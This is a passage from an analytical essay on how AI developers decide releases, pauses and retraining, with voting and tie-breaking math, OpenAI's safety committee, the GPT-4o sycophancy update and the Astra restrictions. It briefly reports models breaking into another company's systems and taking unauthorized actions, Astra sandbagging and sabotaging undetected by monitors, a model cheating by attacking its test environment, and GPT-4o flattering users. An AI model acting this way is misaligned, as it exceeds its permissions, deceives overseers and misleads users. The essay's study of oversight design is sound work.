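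In September 2024, OpenAI named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, as chair of the committee, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other three members. The Associated Press still described a four-person panel in November 2025. OpenAI has not published a voting rule for it. The nonprofit's board defined the committee's authority in a written consent of September 15, 2024, and two years later Not For Private Gain was still asking the company to publish the consent. Unless the consent or the bylaws set a different rule, Delaware law lets a majority of the members present decide if most of the committee attends, so two members could outvote a third while the fourth was away.

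If all four attend and split evenly, the result depends on whether the motion was to approve the release or to halt it, and the California agreement does not specify which. If the chief executive and the four members each judge independently and are wrong 20% of the time, the two stages together let through 0.5% of unsafe models when the committee must vote to approve a release before it goes ahead, and 3.6% when it must vote to stop one the chief executive wants.

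Both figures are far below the 20% for a chief executive acting alone, but they apply only if the committee votes on every release. If it voted on only one in four, the rate of wrong releases would be about 15%, even under the stricter rule. OpenAI has not published how many releases the committee votes on, or how the company interprets "safety and security".

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no pushback. He said its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. His testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who had told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because nobody had seen it impose its values on the company. But the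 public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether management would have accepted a flat refusal.

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. That takes time and staff, but the committee is made up of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it has its own staff for overseeing the company. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who did not sit on the company's board. The other members would therefore be reviewing a chief executive whom they also oversee as company directors, and whose plans they may already have supported.

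The board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 may also make directors cautious. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Stopping one model is a much smaller step than dismissing the chief executive, but a board that expects a similar revolt may prefer to ask for a delay.

### Who decides at other developers

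METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organization that tests AI models, lists internal and external oversight among the features that developers' policies share. The policies differ in who has the last word. Under the frameworks that four other large developers published in 2025:

| Developer | Who decides on a model with dangerous abilities |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council |
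| Microsoft | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Meta | A leadership team |
| Amazon | Senior leadership |

None of these frameworks includes a vote count or a rule for ties. This gap matters more when a council or leadership team decides than when a chief executive decides alone. If the group disagrees, its most senior member may settle the matter, and would then have the final say without a written rule granting it. Anthropic is unusual in requiring two officers to agree, which means either one can block approval.

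Microsoft's rule lets its officers delegate the decision, and OpenAI's chief executive can do the same. Delegating saves time on routine updates, but it may give the decision to someone whose bonus depends on the launch. A developer could avoid this by barring anyone responsible for a product from deciding on its release.

### Rules that send some splits upward

A higher body cannot review everything closely, so an escalation rule has to define which splits reach it. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, give a formal rule for AI agents that want to make risky changes to computer systems, such as shutting down a server. Several evaluators examine each request, and each approves, rejects or abstains. The rule then has three possible results:

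- Reject, if anyone with a veto rejects the request or the number of rejections reaches a limit r.
- Approve, if nobody has vetoed it, rejections are below r and approvals reach k.
- Escalate, in every other case.

In He and Yu's prototype, seven evaluators of five kinds checked things such as written policy, the state of the system and the likely effects of the change. A low-risk request needed three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and a high-risk one needed four from at least three kinds. Requiring different kinds of evaluator is a simple way to stop a like-minded group from supplying all the approvals. He and Yu also keep every evaluator's answer on record because they regard disagreement as evidence of risk.

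The rule was not designed for model releases, but it is easy to apply to them. With five approvers, no vetoes, k = 4 and r = 3, four or five approvals release the model, three or more rejections hold it, and a 3–2 vote for release goes to a higher body. The table assumes that everyone votes, each approver is wrong 20% of the time, and the higher body judges independently.

| Rule | Wrong release | Wrong hold | Loss if C = 100 | Loss if C = 10 |
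|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26.3% | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Escalate 3–2 votes to a body wrong 20% of the time | 1.7% | 9.9% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Escalate 3–2 votes to a body wrong 10% of the time | 1.2% | 7.8% | 0.13 | 0.08 |

If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a wrong hold, escalation does better than both fixed thresholds, even when the higher body is no wiser than a single approver, because someone takes a fresh look at the doubtful cases. If a wrong release is only 10 times as bad, a simple majority does about as well and takes less work. The higher body would have to review about a fifth of all models, nearly all of them safe, and might start approving them out of habit. If it approved every model it reviewed, three votes out of five would be enough for release, and the loss would be 0.34 when a wrong release is 100 times as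 bad.

### Bringing Starliner home

In 2024, NASA had to decide whether two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, should return from the International Space Station in Boeing's Starliner, the spacecraft that had taken them there. Starliner had launched on June 5 on its first flight with a crew, for a planned stay of about a week. As it approached the station, it leaked helium and five of its small maneuvering thrusters failed, although four later recovered. Boeing maintained that Starliner could bring the crew home safely. NASA officials said publicly in early August that their experts disagreed about the risk.

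NASA has a procedure for such disagreements. People who object to a decision can support it anyway or register a formal dissent. If they dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their differing positions and what each recommends, and take the matter to the next level of management. A dissent can go as high as NASA's administrator. Engineering and safety officials also have lines of authority separate from those of the managers who run the program.

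The Starliner question went to a review by senior officials on August 24. NASA's representatives at the review all favored bringing the spacecraft back without its crew, because they could not predict how the thrusters would behave. The administrator, Bill Nelson, announced the decision that day. Starliner landed safely in New Mexico two weeks later, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

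NASA may have been right to hold back the crew even though Starliner landed safely. A 5% chance of killing them would have been far too high, yet with that risk the empty capsule would still have landed safely 95% of the time. Waiting was also fairly safe, since the astronauts could live on the station. Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica had no safe way to wait while their requests for air support went up the chain of command.

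In February 2026, NASA published the much less flattering findings of a later investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Jared Isaacman, by then the administrator, said the most troubling failure was in leadership and decision-making rather than hardware. Disagreements over how to bring the crew home had led to unprofessional conduct while the astronauts were still in orbit. NASA's desire for a second company that could carry astronauts had also influenced its decisions about Starliner.

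The procedure took the decision away from the program, and the officials who made it knew that experts disagreed. It did not keep the argument civil or free the program from pressure to succeed. OpenAI's directors might not learn of such a disagreement, because Appendix B lets them ask for reports but does not require anyone to tell them when the chief executive overrules the advisers. A joint statement like NASA's, sent to the committee whenever that happens, would let the directors hear both sides before the model is released.

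## Breaking a tie by lot

A chair or chief executive who breaks a tie may be under pressure to launch, and colleagues can lobby them before they decide. A random draw avoids both problems. If four approvers split 2–2, someone tosses a coin, and the company releases the model on heads and holds it on tails. The draw ends the deadlock at once and favors no approver and neither option. Any rule that breaks a tie using the votes alone has to favor one of the approvers or one of the options.

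Drawing lots also makes obstruction less effective. On a four-person panel, a member who always votes no raises wrong holds from 10% to 30% when a coin toss settles ties, and from 18% to 49% when a tie means hold. But people can still lobby the approvers. If three of the four want to hold a model, persuading one of them to switch raises the chance of release from zero to 50%.

### What a coin does to accuracy

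Two approvers who are each independently wrong 20% of the time both accept an unsafe model in 4% of cases and split over it in 32%. If they break ties with a fair coin, they release half of the models they split over, so they wrongly release 4% + 16% = 20% of unsafe models, the same as one approver alone. In general, two voters and a coin are right as often as the average of the two voters (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, *Are Two Better than One?*). If one approver is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, the pair is right 80% of the time, so the company would do better to let the first decide alone.

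Four approvers who break ties with a coin flip wrongly release 10.4% of unsafe models. At least three of them approve in 2.7% of cases, and in another 7.7% they tie and the coin flip favors release. A majority vote among three approvers has exactly the same error rate, so adding a fourth does not lower it.

This happens because the fourth vote matters only when it turns a 2–1 majority into a tie. When a model is unsafe, the first three members wrongly vote 2–1 for release in 9.6% of cases. The fourth objects in 80% of those, which gives the panel a chance to avoid the mistake in 7.7% of all cases. The first three correctly vote 2–1 for a hold in 38.4% of cases, and the fourth wrongly disagrees in 20% of those, which puts a correct decision at risk in another 7.7% of all cases. The coin settles each of these ties correctly half the time, so the gains and losses cancel.

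A fourth approver who was right 90% of the time would cut the error rate to 8.0%, while one who was right 70% of the time would raise it to 12.8%. Adding an equally accurate fourth approver is worthwhile only if the panel breaks ties with something more accurate than a coin toss, such as more tests.

Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, note that an even-numbered group that breaks ties by coin toss is exactly as accurate as the same group with an extra member who is right half the time. A separate chair who votes only on ties will therefore do better than a coin if the chair judges independently and is right more than half the time.

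### Unequal costs and repeated draws

The main safety objection is that a coin gives the same odds however bad a wrong release would be. Its average loss is always halfway between the losses from holding on ties and releasing on them, so one of those defaults does better than the coin unless they are equally good. With four approvers, the usual 5% share of unsafe models, and a wrong release 100 times as bad as a wrong hold, the coin's average loss is 0.62, twice the loss from holding on ties.

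If a board cannot agree whether the ratio is 10 or 100 and thinks the two figures equally likely, holding on ties has a lower expected loss (0.25) than tossing a coin (0.38). The coin does better than holding if the ratio is 10, but much worse if it is 100.

Repeated draws make the problem worse. A company can submit a held model again, but it may not be able to undo a release. If the panel splits every time and tosses a fair coin after each split, the chance that the company has released the model after k rounds is:

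P(release within k rounds) = 1 − 0.5^k

If a rejected release can be voted on again, and each vote ties and is settled by a fair coin toss, the chance of approval is 50% after one round, 75% after two, 87.5% after three and about 97% after five. The procedure therefore strongly favors release, even though each toss is fair. A product team that knows this has little reason to answer the objectors, since it can wait for the next toss.

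The simplest remedy is to allow only one draw per model. The rule must then define what counts as a new model, or a developer could make a trivial change and claim another draw. The rule could instead lower the chance of approval in each round. A 13% chance per draw would keep the total chance at about 50% over five rounds, but a panel rarely knows in advance how many rounds there will be.

Requiring new evidence before a resubmission is better, because it might change the votes. The Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, has a similar rule. According to its *Glossary*, a tied matter waits until the next meeting. After a second tie, the matter goes back to committee if at least half of the members present want that, and otherwise a lot decides it. A third tie is always decided by lot. Feys describes how sports leagues similarly compare goal difference, goals scored and other records before drawing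 lots. A release panel could follow the Swedish steps, but run new tests instead of sending the matter to committee, and hold the release instead of drawing lots.

### Why a weighted draw turns into a default

A lottery does not have to be fair in the sense of 50–50. If wrong releases are worse, the panel could release a model after a tie with a probability w of, say, 10%. If q is the chance that the model is unsafe after the tie, and the costs are 1 and C as before, the expected loss is:

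L(w) = w × q × C + (1 − w) × (1 − q)

The table uses q = 5%, the figure for a tie between equally good approvers.

| Chance of release after a tie | Loss if C = 100 | Loss if C = 19 | Loss if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (always hold) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 1.36 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 50% (fair coin) | 2.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 100% (always release) | 5.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The formula is a straight line in w, so its lowest point is at one end. If q × C is greater than 1 − q, the best weight is 0, and if it is smaller, the best weight is 1. The weight makes no difference only when the two are equal, which happens here at a ratio of 19. A panel that chooses the weight to minimize expected loss will therefore almost always choose an ordinary default. Being unsure about C doesn't change this, because the panel can use its average estimate.

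The odds could instead depend on the votes. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes a lottery for research grants in which a small change in one proposal's score doesn't cause a large jump in any proposal's chances. On a release panel, the simplest equivalent would be to make the chance of release equal to the share of yes votes, such as 75% after a 3–1 vote. But this gives the same odds as picking one approver at random and letting that person decide. Feld and Grofman point out that a group using such a method is only as accurate as its average member. A release panel using it would lose the benefit of majority voting and wrongly release 20% of unsafe models, however many approvers it had.

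The formula leaves out what a developer might learn from random releases. A developer that released some tied models at random and held others could study how often the released ones caused trouble, without the bias that comes from choosing which to release. This might make sense for minor updates with small, reversible effects, but the experiment would itself be dangerous with a model that could help someone build a weapon.

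### Tied elections

Many US states break tied elections by lot. In a race for Virginia's House of Delegates, the two candidates each received 11,608 votes. In January 2018 officials drew a name from a bowl, and the Republican, David Yancey, won the seat (CNN, 2018). The draw could have decided the balance of power in the chamber (William & Mary's *State of Elections* blog, 2018). A 2014 Washington Post count found that 35 states used a coin toss, a drawing or something similar (cited in KERA News, 2017). Some other states vote again. Public Interest Legal Foundation's *Tie Breaking Chart* (2023) lists Georgia, Connecticut and Maryland among those that hold special runoffs.

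Stanford law professor Pamela Karlan, quoted on Election Law Blog, thinks drawing lots is probably fairer than holding a new election. A rerun costs money, burdens voters and is likely to attract fewer of them. These are good reasons in an election, but they apply much less to a release panel, whose four members can easily meet again after another week of tests.

Ties are much rarer in large elections than on small panels. No US Senate race has ever tied, according to Votebeat (2025), whereas four approvers who are each wrong 20% of the time will tie on about 15% of models. A small panel would therefore regularly make decisions by drawing lots, which is a last resort in elections.

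The Swedish parliament's rules for drawing lots date back to 1810 (Riksdag, 1959), but it seldom needed them until the 1973 election gave the two political blocs 175 seats each. It then had to settle many votes by lot. Sweden cut the number of seats to 349 from the next election onward, which made ties less likely, though they can still happen when members are absent or abstain. In June 2022 the government's budget passed by 174 votes to 173. A tie could have been decided by lot, according to The Local's *Swedish parliament approves government's budget* (2022).

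### Research grants

Research funders draw lots because reviewers often can't tell which proposals near the funding cutoff are better. Heyard (2021) reports that reviewers and panels agree least about those proposals and introduces a statistical model for ranking them. In the usual design, the funder accepts the best proposals, rejects the weakest and draws lots among those in the middle.

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) draws lots only when evaluators can find no objective difference between proposals. In March 2021 this affected 9 of the 278 proposals it evaluated in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering, according to the SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*. Staff put the proposals' numbers in opaque capsules, and someone draws the capsules from a clear bowl. The foundation films the process and tells applicants when a lot decided their case. The SNSF reports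 that applicants in a pilot between 2018 and 2020 generally accepted such decisions.

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, goes further and draws lots among all the applications for its small grants that pass a quality check. About 60% of applicants pass. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose by about 70% in the first three years, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications also rose six points, from 13% to 19%, so the scheme may have changed who applied more than it changed their success rate. The academy's chief executive also said that rejected applicants were more accepting of the result, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery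 popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

A German foundation draws lots before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* found that after the foundation adopted this process, more women received funding and the estimated cost of the process fell. These evaluations show encouraging results for fairness and workload, but they do not measure whether lotteries pick better research. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because three years was too short to judge the results of grants that last up to two years. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* describes, only as a thought experiment, a randomized trial that would measure how much patients benefit from health research.

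*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that drawing lots among all proposals above a minimum standard can let a weaker proposal win while a clearly stronger one loses. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* holds that lotteries are reasonable only after an evaluation, and warns that they could reduce public trust if they make peer review matter less.

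In a well-designed grant lottery, reviewers have already agreed that every proposal in the draw deserves money, so the worst likely result is that a good project loses to a slightly less good one. A tied vote on releasing a model is different because half of the approvers think release is unsafe.

### What AI developers could use a lot for

No AI developer, law or published proposal is known to use a lottery to decide whether to release a model. METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in December 2025, but these companies don't necessarily have a better rule for ties. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most providers use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final say or a veto.

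Drawing lots would be more useful when both options are safe enough. For example, the approvers might agree to release a model but split over which of two adequate safeguards to use, or whether to launch on Tuesday or the following Monday. On average, tossing a fair coin then gives up only half the difference in value between the better option and the worse one, which may be less than what would be lost by holding another meeting. The USENIX Security conference has used a lottery this way to choose which accepted papers would get long talks. The Riksdag makes a similar distinction, since it draws lots immediately after a tie in a preparatory vote but can go through three tied votes before drawing lots on the final decision. Before any draw, each approver should confirm in writing that both options are acceptable, because otherwise a safety dispute could end up being settled by chance.

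A company can also draw lots to choose who joins the panel. Suppose two reviewers each accept 20% of unsafe models, release needs two votes out of three, and management can pick the third reviewer from a pool of ten. Nine people in the pool also accept 20%, but one accepts 50%. If management picks the lenient reviewer, the panel releases 20% of unsafe models, the same share as one of the stricter reviewers would alone. If the third reviewer is drawn by lot, the average is 11.4%. The company should remove anyone with a conflict of interest from the pool, then draw once, before the reviewers have expressed a view on the model. Filming the draw, as the SNSF does, would make it harder for anyone to keep drawing until they got the name they wanted.

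## Deciding to pause, withdraw or retrain a model

Disagreement among approvers usually keeps a model from being released, but after release it leaves the model in use, even if the model is dangerous. If a developer requires all three of its approvers to agree to a release and uses the same rule for withdrawals, a single approver can block the removal of a dangerous model as well as its release.

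Withdrawing a model can also do harm, because many people rely on such models for daily work or personal advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in the spring of 2025. To limit this harm, developers often prefer a milder step, such as changing the model's instructions, switching off one function or going back to an earlier version. Weaker evidence can justify a milder step, so a developer needs more than one stop rule.

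### How many alarms should stop a model

Suppose five monitors, either teams or automated systems, watch a model in use. Each detects a real danger 60% of the time and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe periods, and their errors are independent. If any one alarm stops the model, the chance of missing a danger is 0.4⁵, or 1.0%, and the chance of a false stop in a safe period is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. The binomial formula used earlier for approvers gives the rest of the table. The last column assumes that one period in a hundred brings a real danger.

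| Alarms that stop the model | Missed dangers | Safe periods with a false stop | Share of stops with a real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0% | 22.6% | 4% |
| Two | 8.7% | 2.3% | 29% |
| Three | 31.7% | 0.1% | 86% |
| All five | 92.2% | Under 0.01% | Over 99% |

Requiring unanimity is the most cautious rule for releasing a model but the least cautious for stopping one. With the same 1% chance of danger, one alarm should be enough to stop a model if missing a danger is more than about 260 times as bad as a false stop. Two alarms are best if it is between 9 and 260 times as bad, and three are better than two if it is less than 9 times as bad.

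These figures depend on the monitors being independent. If all five shared a single judgment half the time, for example because they read the same logs, the one-alarm rule would miss 20.5% of dangers instead of 1%.

### One to stop, several to restart

A developer has reason to let one monitor stop a model but require several reviewers to agree before it restarts. When an alarm sounds, nobody has had time to investigate, and waiting may be dangerous. Once the model is off, reviewers have time to look for the cause. A false stop that lasts a day is much less disruptive than one that lasts a month, so a developer that can restart quickly can use a more sensitive alarm.

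Let m be the chance that the monitors miss a danger and f the chance of a false stop. Let w be the chance that the reviewers restart a dangerous model and v the chance that they refuse to restart a safe one. Then:

P(danger continues) = m + (1 − m) × w

P(long false stop) = f × v

Suppose three reviewers decide within a day whether to restart the model. Each is wrong 10% of the time, half the usual rate in these examples, because they know what the monitor found and can test it. Losses are measured in days without the model. A false stop loses 1 day if the reviewers restart the model and 30 days if they refuse. The first three rows have no review, so every stop lasts 30 days. Stopping a real danger counts as no loss, and D is the loss from a danger that continues.

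| Rule | Dangers that continue | Safe periods with a month's stop | Loss if D = 1,000 | Loss if D = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three alarms, no review | 31.7% | 0.1% | 3.21 | 31.78 |
| Two alarms, no review | 8.7% | 2.3% | 1.54 | 9.37 |
| One alarm, no review | 1.0% | 22.6% | 6.82 | 7.74 |
| One alarm, any reviewer can restart | 27.8% | 0.02% | 3.02 | 28.08 |
| One alarm, two of three must agree to restart | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0.79 | 4.20 |
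| One alarm, all three must agree to restart | 1.1% | 6.1% | 2.10 | 3.11 |

If any one monitor can stop the model and two of three reviewers must agree to restart it, the loss is about half that of the best rule without a review. If the loss from a continuing danger is ten times as large, all three reviewers should have to agree to the restart. Letting any one reviewer restart the model wastes most of the benefit of a sensitive alarm.

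The design depends on the reviewers learning something new. If the reviewers were wrong 20% of the time, the loss with two of three would be 2.03 at the lower cost, and the developer would do better to wait for two alarms and skip the review.

It also has drawbacks that the table leaves out. If each period is a month, users would face nearly three false stops a year. About 96% of all stops would be false alarms, so reviewers might start approving restarts out of habit. If just one of the five monitors raised a false alarm in 30% of safe periods, false stops would rise from 23% to 43%. Someone who simply wanted the model withdrawn could also keep stopping it. A developer can prevent this by requiring new evidence for a second stop once the reviewers have cleared the first.

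### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and completed the rollout the next day. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Despite these concerns, OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

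The metrics were weaker evidence than they looked, because none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious fault of this kind, and faulty and sound updates pass the standard tests equally often. The chance of a fault then stays at 10% however many of these tests an update passes. If testers feel uneasy about half of the faulty updates but only a tenth of the sound ones, an update that makes them uneasy has a 36% chance of being faulty. The trial with users may even have made the fault look like an improvement, since people often like being flattered. OpenAI thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause the problem.

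By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. Users kept a working chatbot throughout, so stopping the update was much easier than withdrawing a model with no predecessor.

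OpenAI then promised to block launches over problems with things like deception, reliability or personality, even if the metrics look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also promised tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers. It did not specify how many testers must object. If five testers each independently objected to 5% of sound updates, letting any one of them block a launch would hold back 23% of sound updates, as with the five monitors. A sensible compromise would be to run more tests after one objection and block the launch after two.

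### The restrictions on Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI restricted work on an unreleased model after several of its other models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during an internal test. On its research clusters, OpenAI immediately paused work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access.

Astra was not involved in the break-in. But on August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, without first requiring proof that the model was dangerous. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had in effect been asked to prove that the Challenger launch was unsafe.

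OpenAI also described a stop rule for individual tasks. If its automated monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Doubt or disagreement therefore leads to a pause, which is the right default for a possible cyberattack.

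The rule doesn't specify whether one team can dismiss an alarm or all three must agree. If each team would independently dismiss 20% of real dangers, together they would dismiss 49% when any one team can decide, but fewer than 1% when all three must agree. It is also unclear what happens if nobody responds to the alarm. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's own account it depends on the teams acting.

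OpenAI resumed work in stages. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and reviewed other work one workload at a time, giving priority to safety research. OpenAI says it restarted its large training run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold. Splitting up the work this way shortens the delay from an unnecessary pause, because safe work can resume before staff have resolved every problem. Even so, OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

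OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. A limited set of organizations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

To justify the release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, it gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Both results were large improvements on the behavior that had caused the alarm. But OpenAI has not published who agreed to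 restart the training, or whether anyone objected.

The stop rule also depends on monitors that Astra may be able to evade. OpenAI reports that when testers told Astra to hide from the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. If each of the five monitors in the earlier example detected only 30% of dangers instead of 60%, the one-alarm rule would miss 17% of dangers instead of 1%, and the three-alarm rule would miss 84%.

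OpenAI uses similar monitors for Astra's customers, which automatically stop activity that may be unauthorized. The task ends if the customer is using Astra through another company's software, but ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may ask the user to review the action and then let them continue. A single monitor can therefore stop a task, but in those two products restarting it needs only the approval of one user, who usually wants it finished. Leaving the decision to that user is reasonable when the action affects only their own files, but less reasonable when it could damage somebody else's systems.

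### Anthropic's promises to delay

Anthropic also paused some training that summer, after incidents that included its Mythos 5 model taking unauthorized actions during a British government test. The pause lasted several weeks and covered higher-risk training environments for unreleased models, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Most training then resumed, but some environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand or improve an automated monitor.

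Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that these pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needs predictable and verifiable slowdowns instead of "ad hoc decisions". Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to this, because it committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

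Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, citing the risk that a lone pause would help less careful rivals. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Under its current policy, Anthropic instead promises a delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. It defines such a model as one that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, probably because AI is automating the research.

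| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
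| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises do not cover the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. They also rarely apply when the evidence is unclear. Suppose four competitors all have good safeguards, and Anthropic has a 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each one. It would have strong evidence about all four only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The rest of the time, the second promise would not require a delay, even though every competitor was being careful.

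An April revision made explicit that Anthropic may still pause outside these situations, and the policy commits the company to "strongly consider" pausing. That leaves the decision to whoever is in charge at the time, which the old pledge was meant to avoid.

Defenders of the change argue that the old pledge was never as firm as it seemed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions also said that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Defenders therefore see the new policy as more honest about what the company would do under pressure.

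Critics reply that a company's safety promise is worth little if the company can drop it when it becomes expensive. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the change, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments and some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, according to the essay's version on the forum LessWrong.

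The pauses since February show that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a binding pledge, but its pause in training followed embarrassing incidents. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that it would stop before an incident while a competitor was catching up. Anthropic might have broken the old pledge in that situation too, but it would at least have had to explain its decision publicly.

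### Replacing one version with another

A vote on a retrained model is a choice between two versions, and the usual tie rule keeps the one in use. Let p be the chance that the new version is worse, G the benefit of switching if it is better and B the harm of switching if it is worse. Switching is the better choice if:

(1 − p) × G > p × B

A tie between equally good approvers leaves p unchanged, as with release votes. When p is 20%, the developer should switch after a tie only if G is more than a quarter of B.

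For a routine update, the gain G is usually small. Suppose the new version has an 80% chance of writing slightly better, a gain of 1, and a 20% chance of introducing a fault, a loss of 20. Switching has an expected gain of 0.8 and an expected loss of 4, so the old version should stay. Users lose little by waiting, and the developer knows much more about a model that has been in use for months.

The same rule is unsafe if the version in use has a serious flaw. If the new version would remove a harm of 30, the expected gain from switching is 24, far more than the expected loss of 4, so a tie should favor the new version. Such a flaw could emerge when attackers find a way around the old model's safeguards, or when an update proves faulty after launch, as one to GPT-4o did.

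A developer can often avoid choosing between a flawed version and an uncertain one if its tie rule falls back to the last version with no unresolved safety problem, rather than to whichever version is in use. In GPT-4o's case, this would have meant going back to the earlier model. The developer has to keep the fallback version ready to run and practice switching to it. If no version is safe enough, the fallback should be to turn off the dangerous function until the approvers agree on a fix.

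Comparing each version only with the last one can also hide a slow decline. If every update makes a model 2% worse on some measure, and approvers notice only changes of 5% or more, they could approve ten updates and end up with a model that is 22% worse. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before merging them into one update. Its early assessment was that several changes to GPT-4o, which had each looked beneficial, may together have made the model sycophantic. Approvers therefore need to vote on the finished model, even if they have already approved each change.

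### Votes on changes to a shared model

Voting on changes is harder when voters have different private evidence. O'Hare (2026), in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, studied organizations that share a small neural network that applies a published rule, such as a limit on the voltage a spacecraft part may carry. Each organization has private test records showing where the rule is wrong for its own parts, and proposes corrections to the network. In a pilot with artificial data, O'Hare tested deciding on these corrections by majority, unanimity and veto.

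Under a two-of-three majority, a hostile change that harmed one party passed with the votes of the two parties it did not affect. When two parties wanted opposite corrections, each won in turn, so the model alternated between the two corrections and kept the last one proposed.

Giving every party a veto did not prevent mistakes or obstruction. When the records contained errors, a party that was wrong blocked the correct fix in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases (16%). When the parties' needs conflicted, the only limit all three accepted went wrong in an area where one party had no data. It broke as many cases as it repaired, and nobody objected because nobody could see the damage. A unanimous yes can therefore show only that the voters all missed the same problem, as OpenAI's favorable tests of GPT-4o did.

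The veto also revealed private information. One party made nine proposals, watched how another party voted, and estimated the other's private limit at 37, close to the true limit of 38. A product team could similarly submit slightly different versions of a model until it learned what a secret safety test measures. It could then train the model to pass that test without making the model safer. O'Hare suggests limiting how many proposals each party can submit, and a developer could likewise limit resubmissions.

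O'Hare found that the conflicts went away if a veto stood only when an independent laboratory had remeasured the disputed cases. But the experiment gave the laboratory the true answers, so this remedy was bound to work. A real laboratory would make mistakes and take time. Still, asking someone else to reproduce an objector's evidence seems a good way to protect an urgent fix from a mistaken veto, if the retest is quick.

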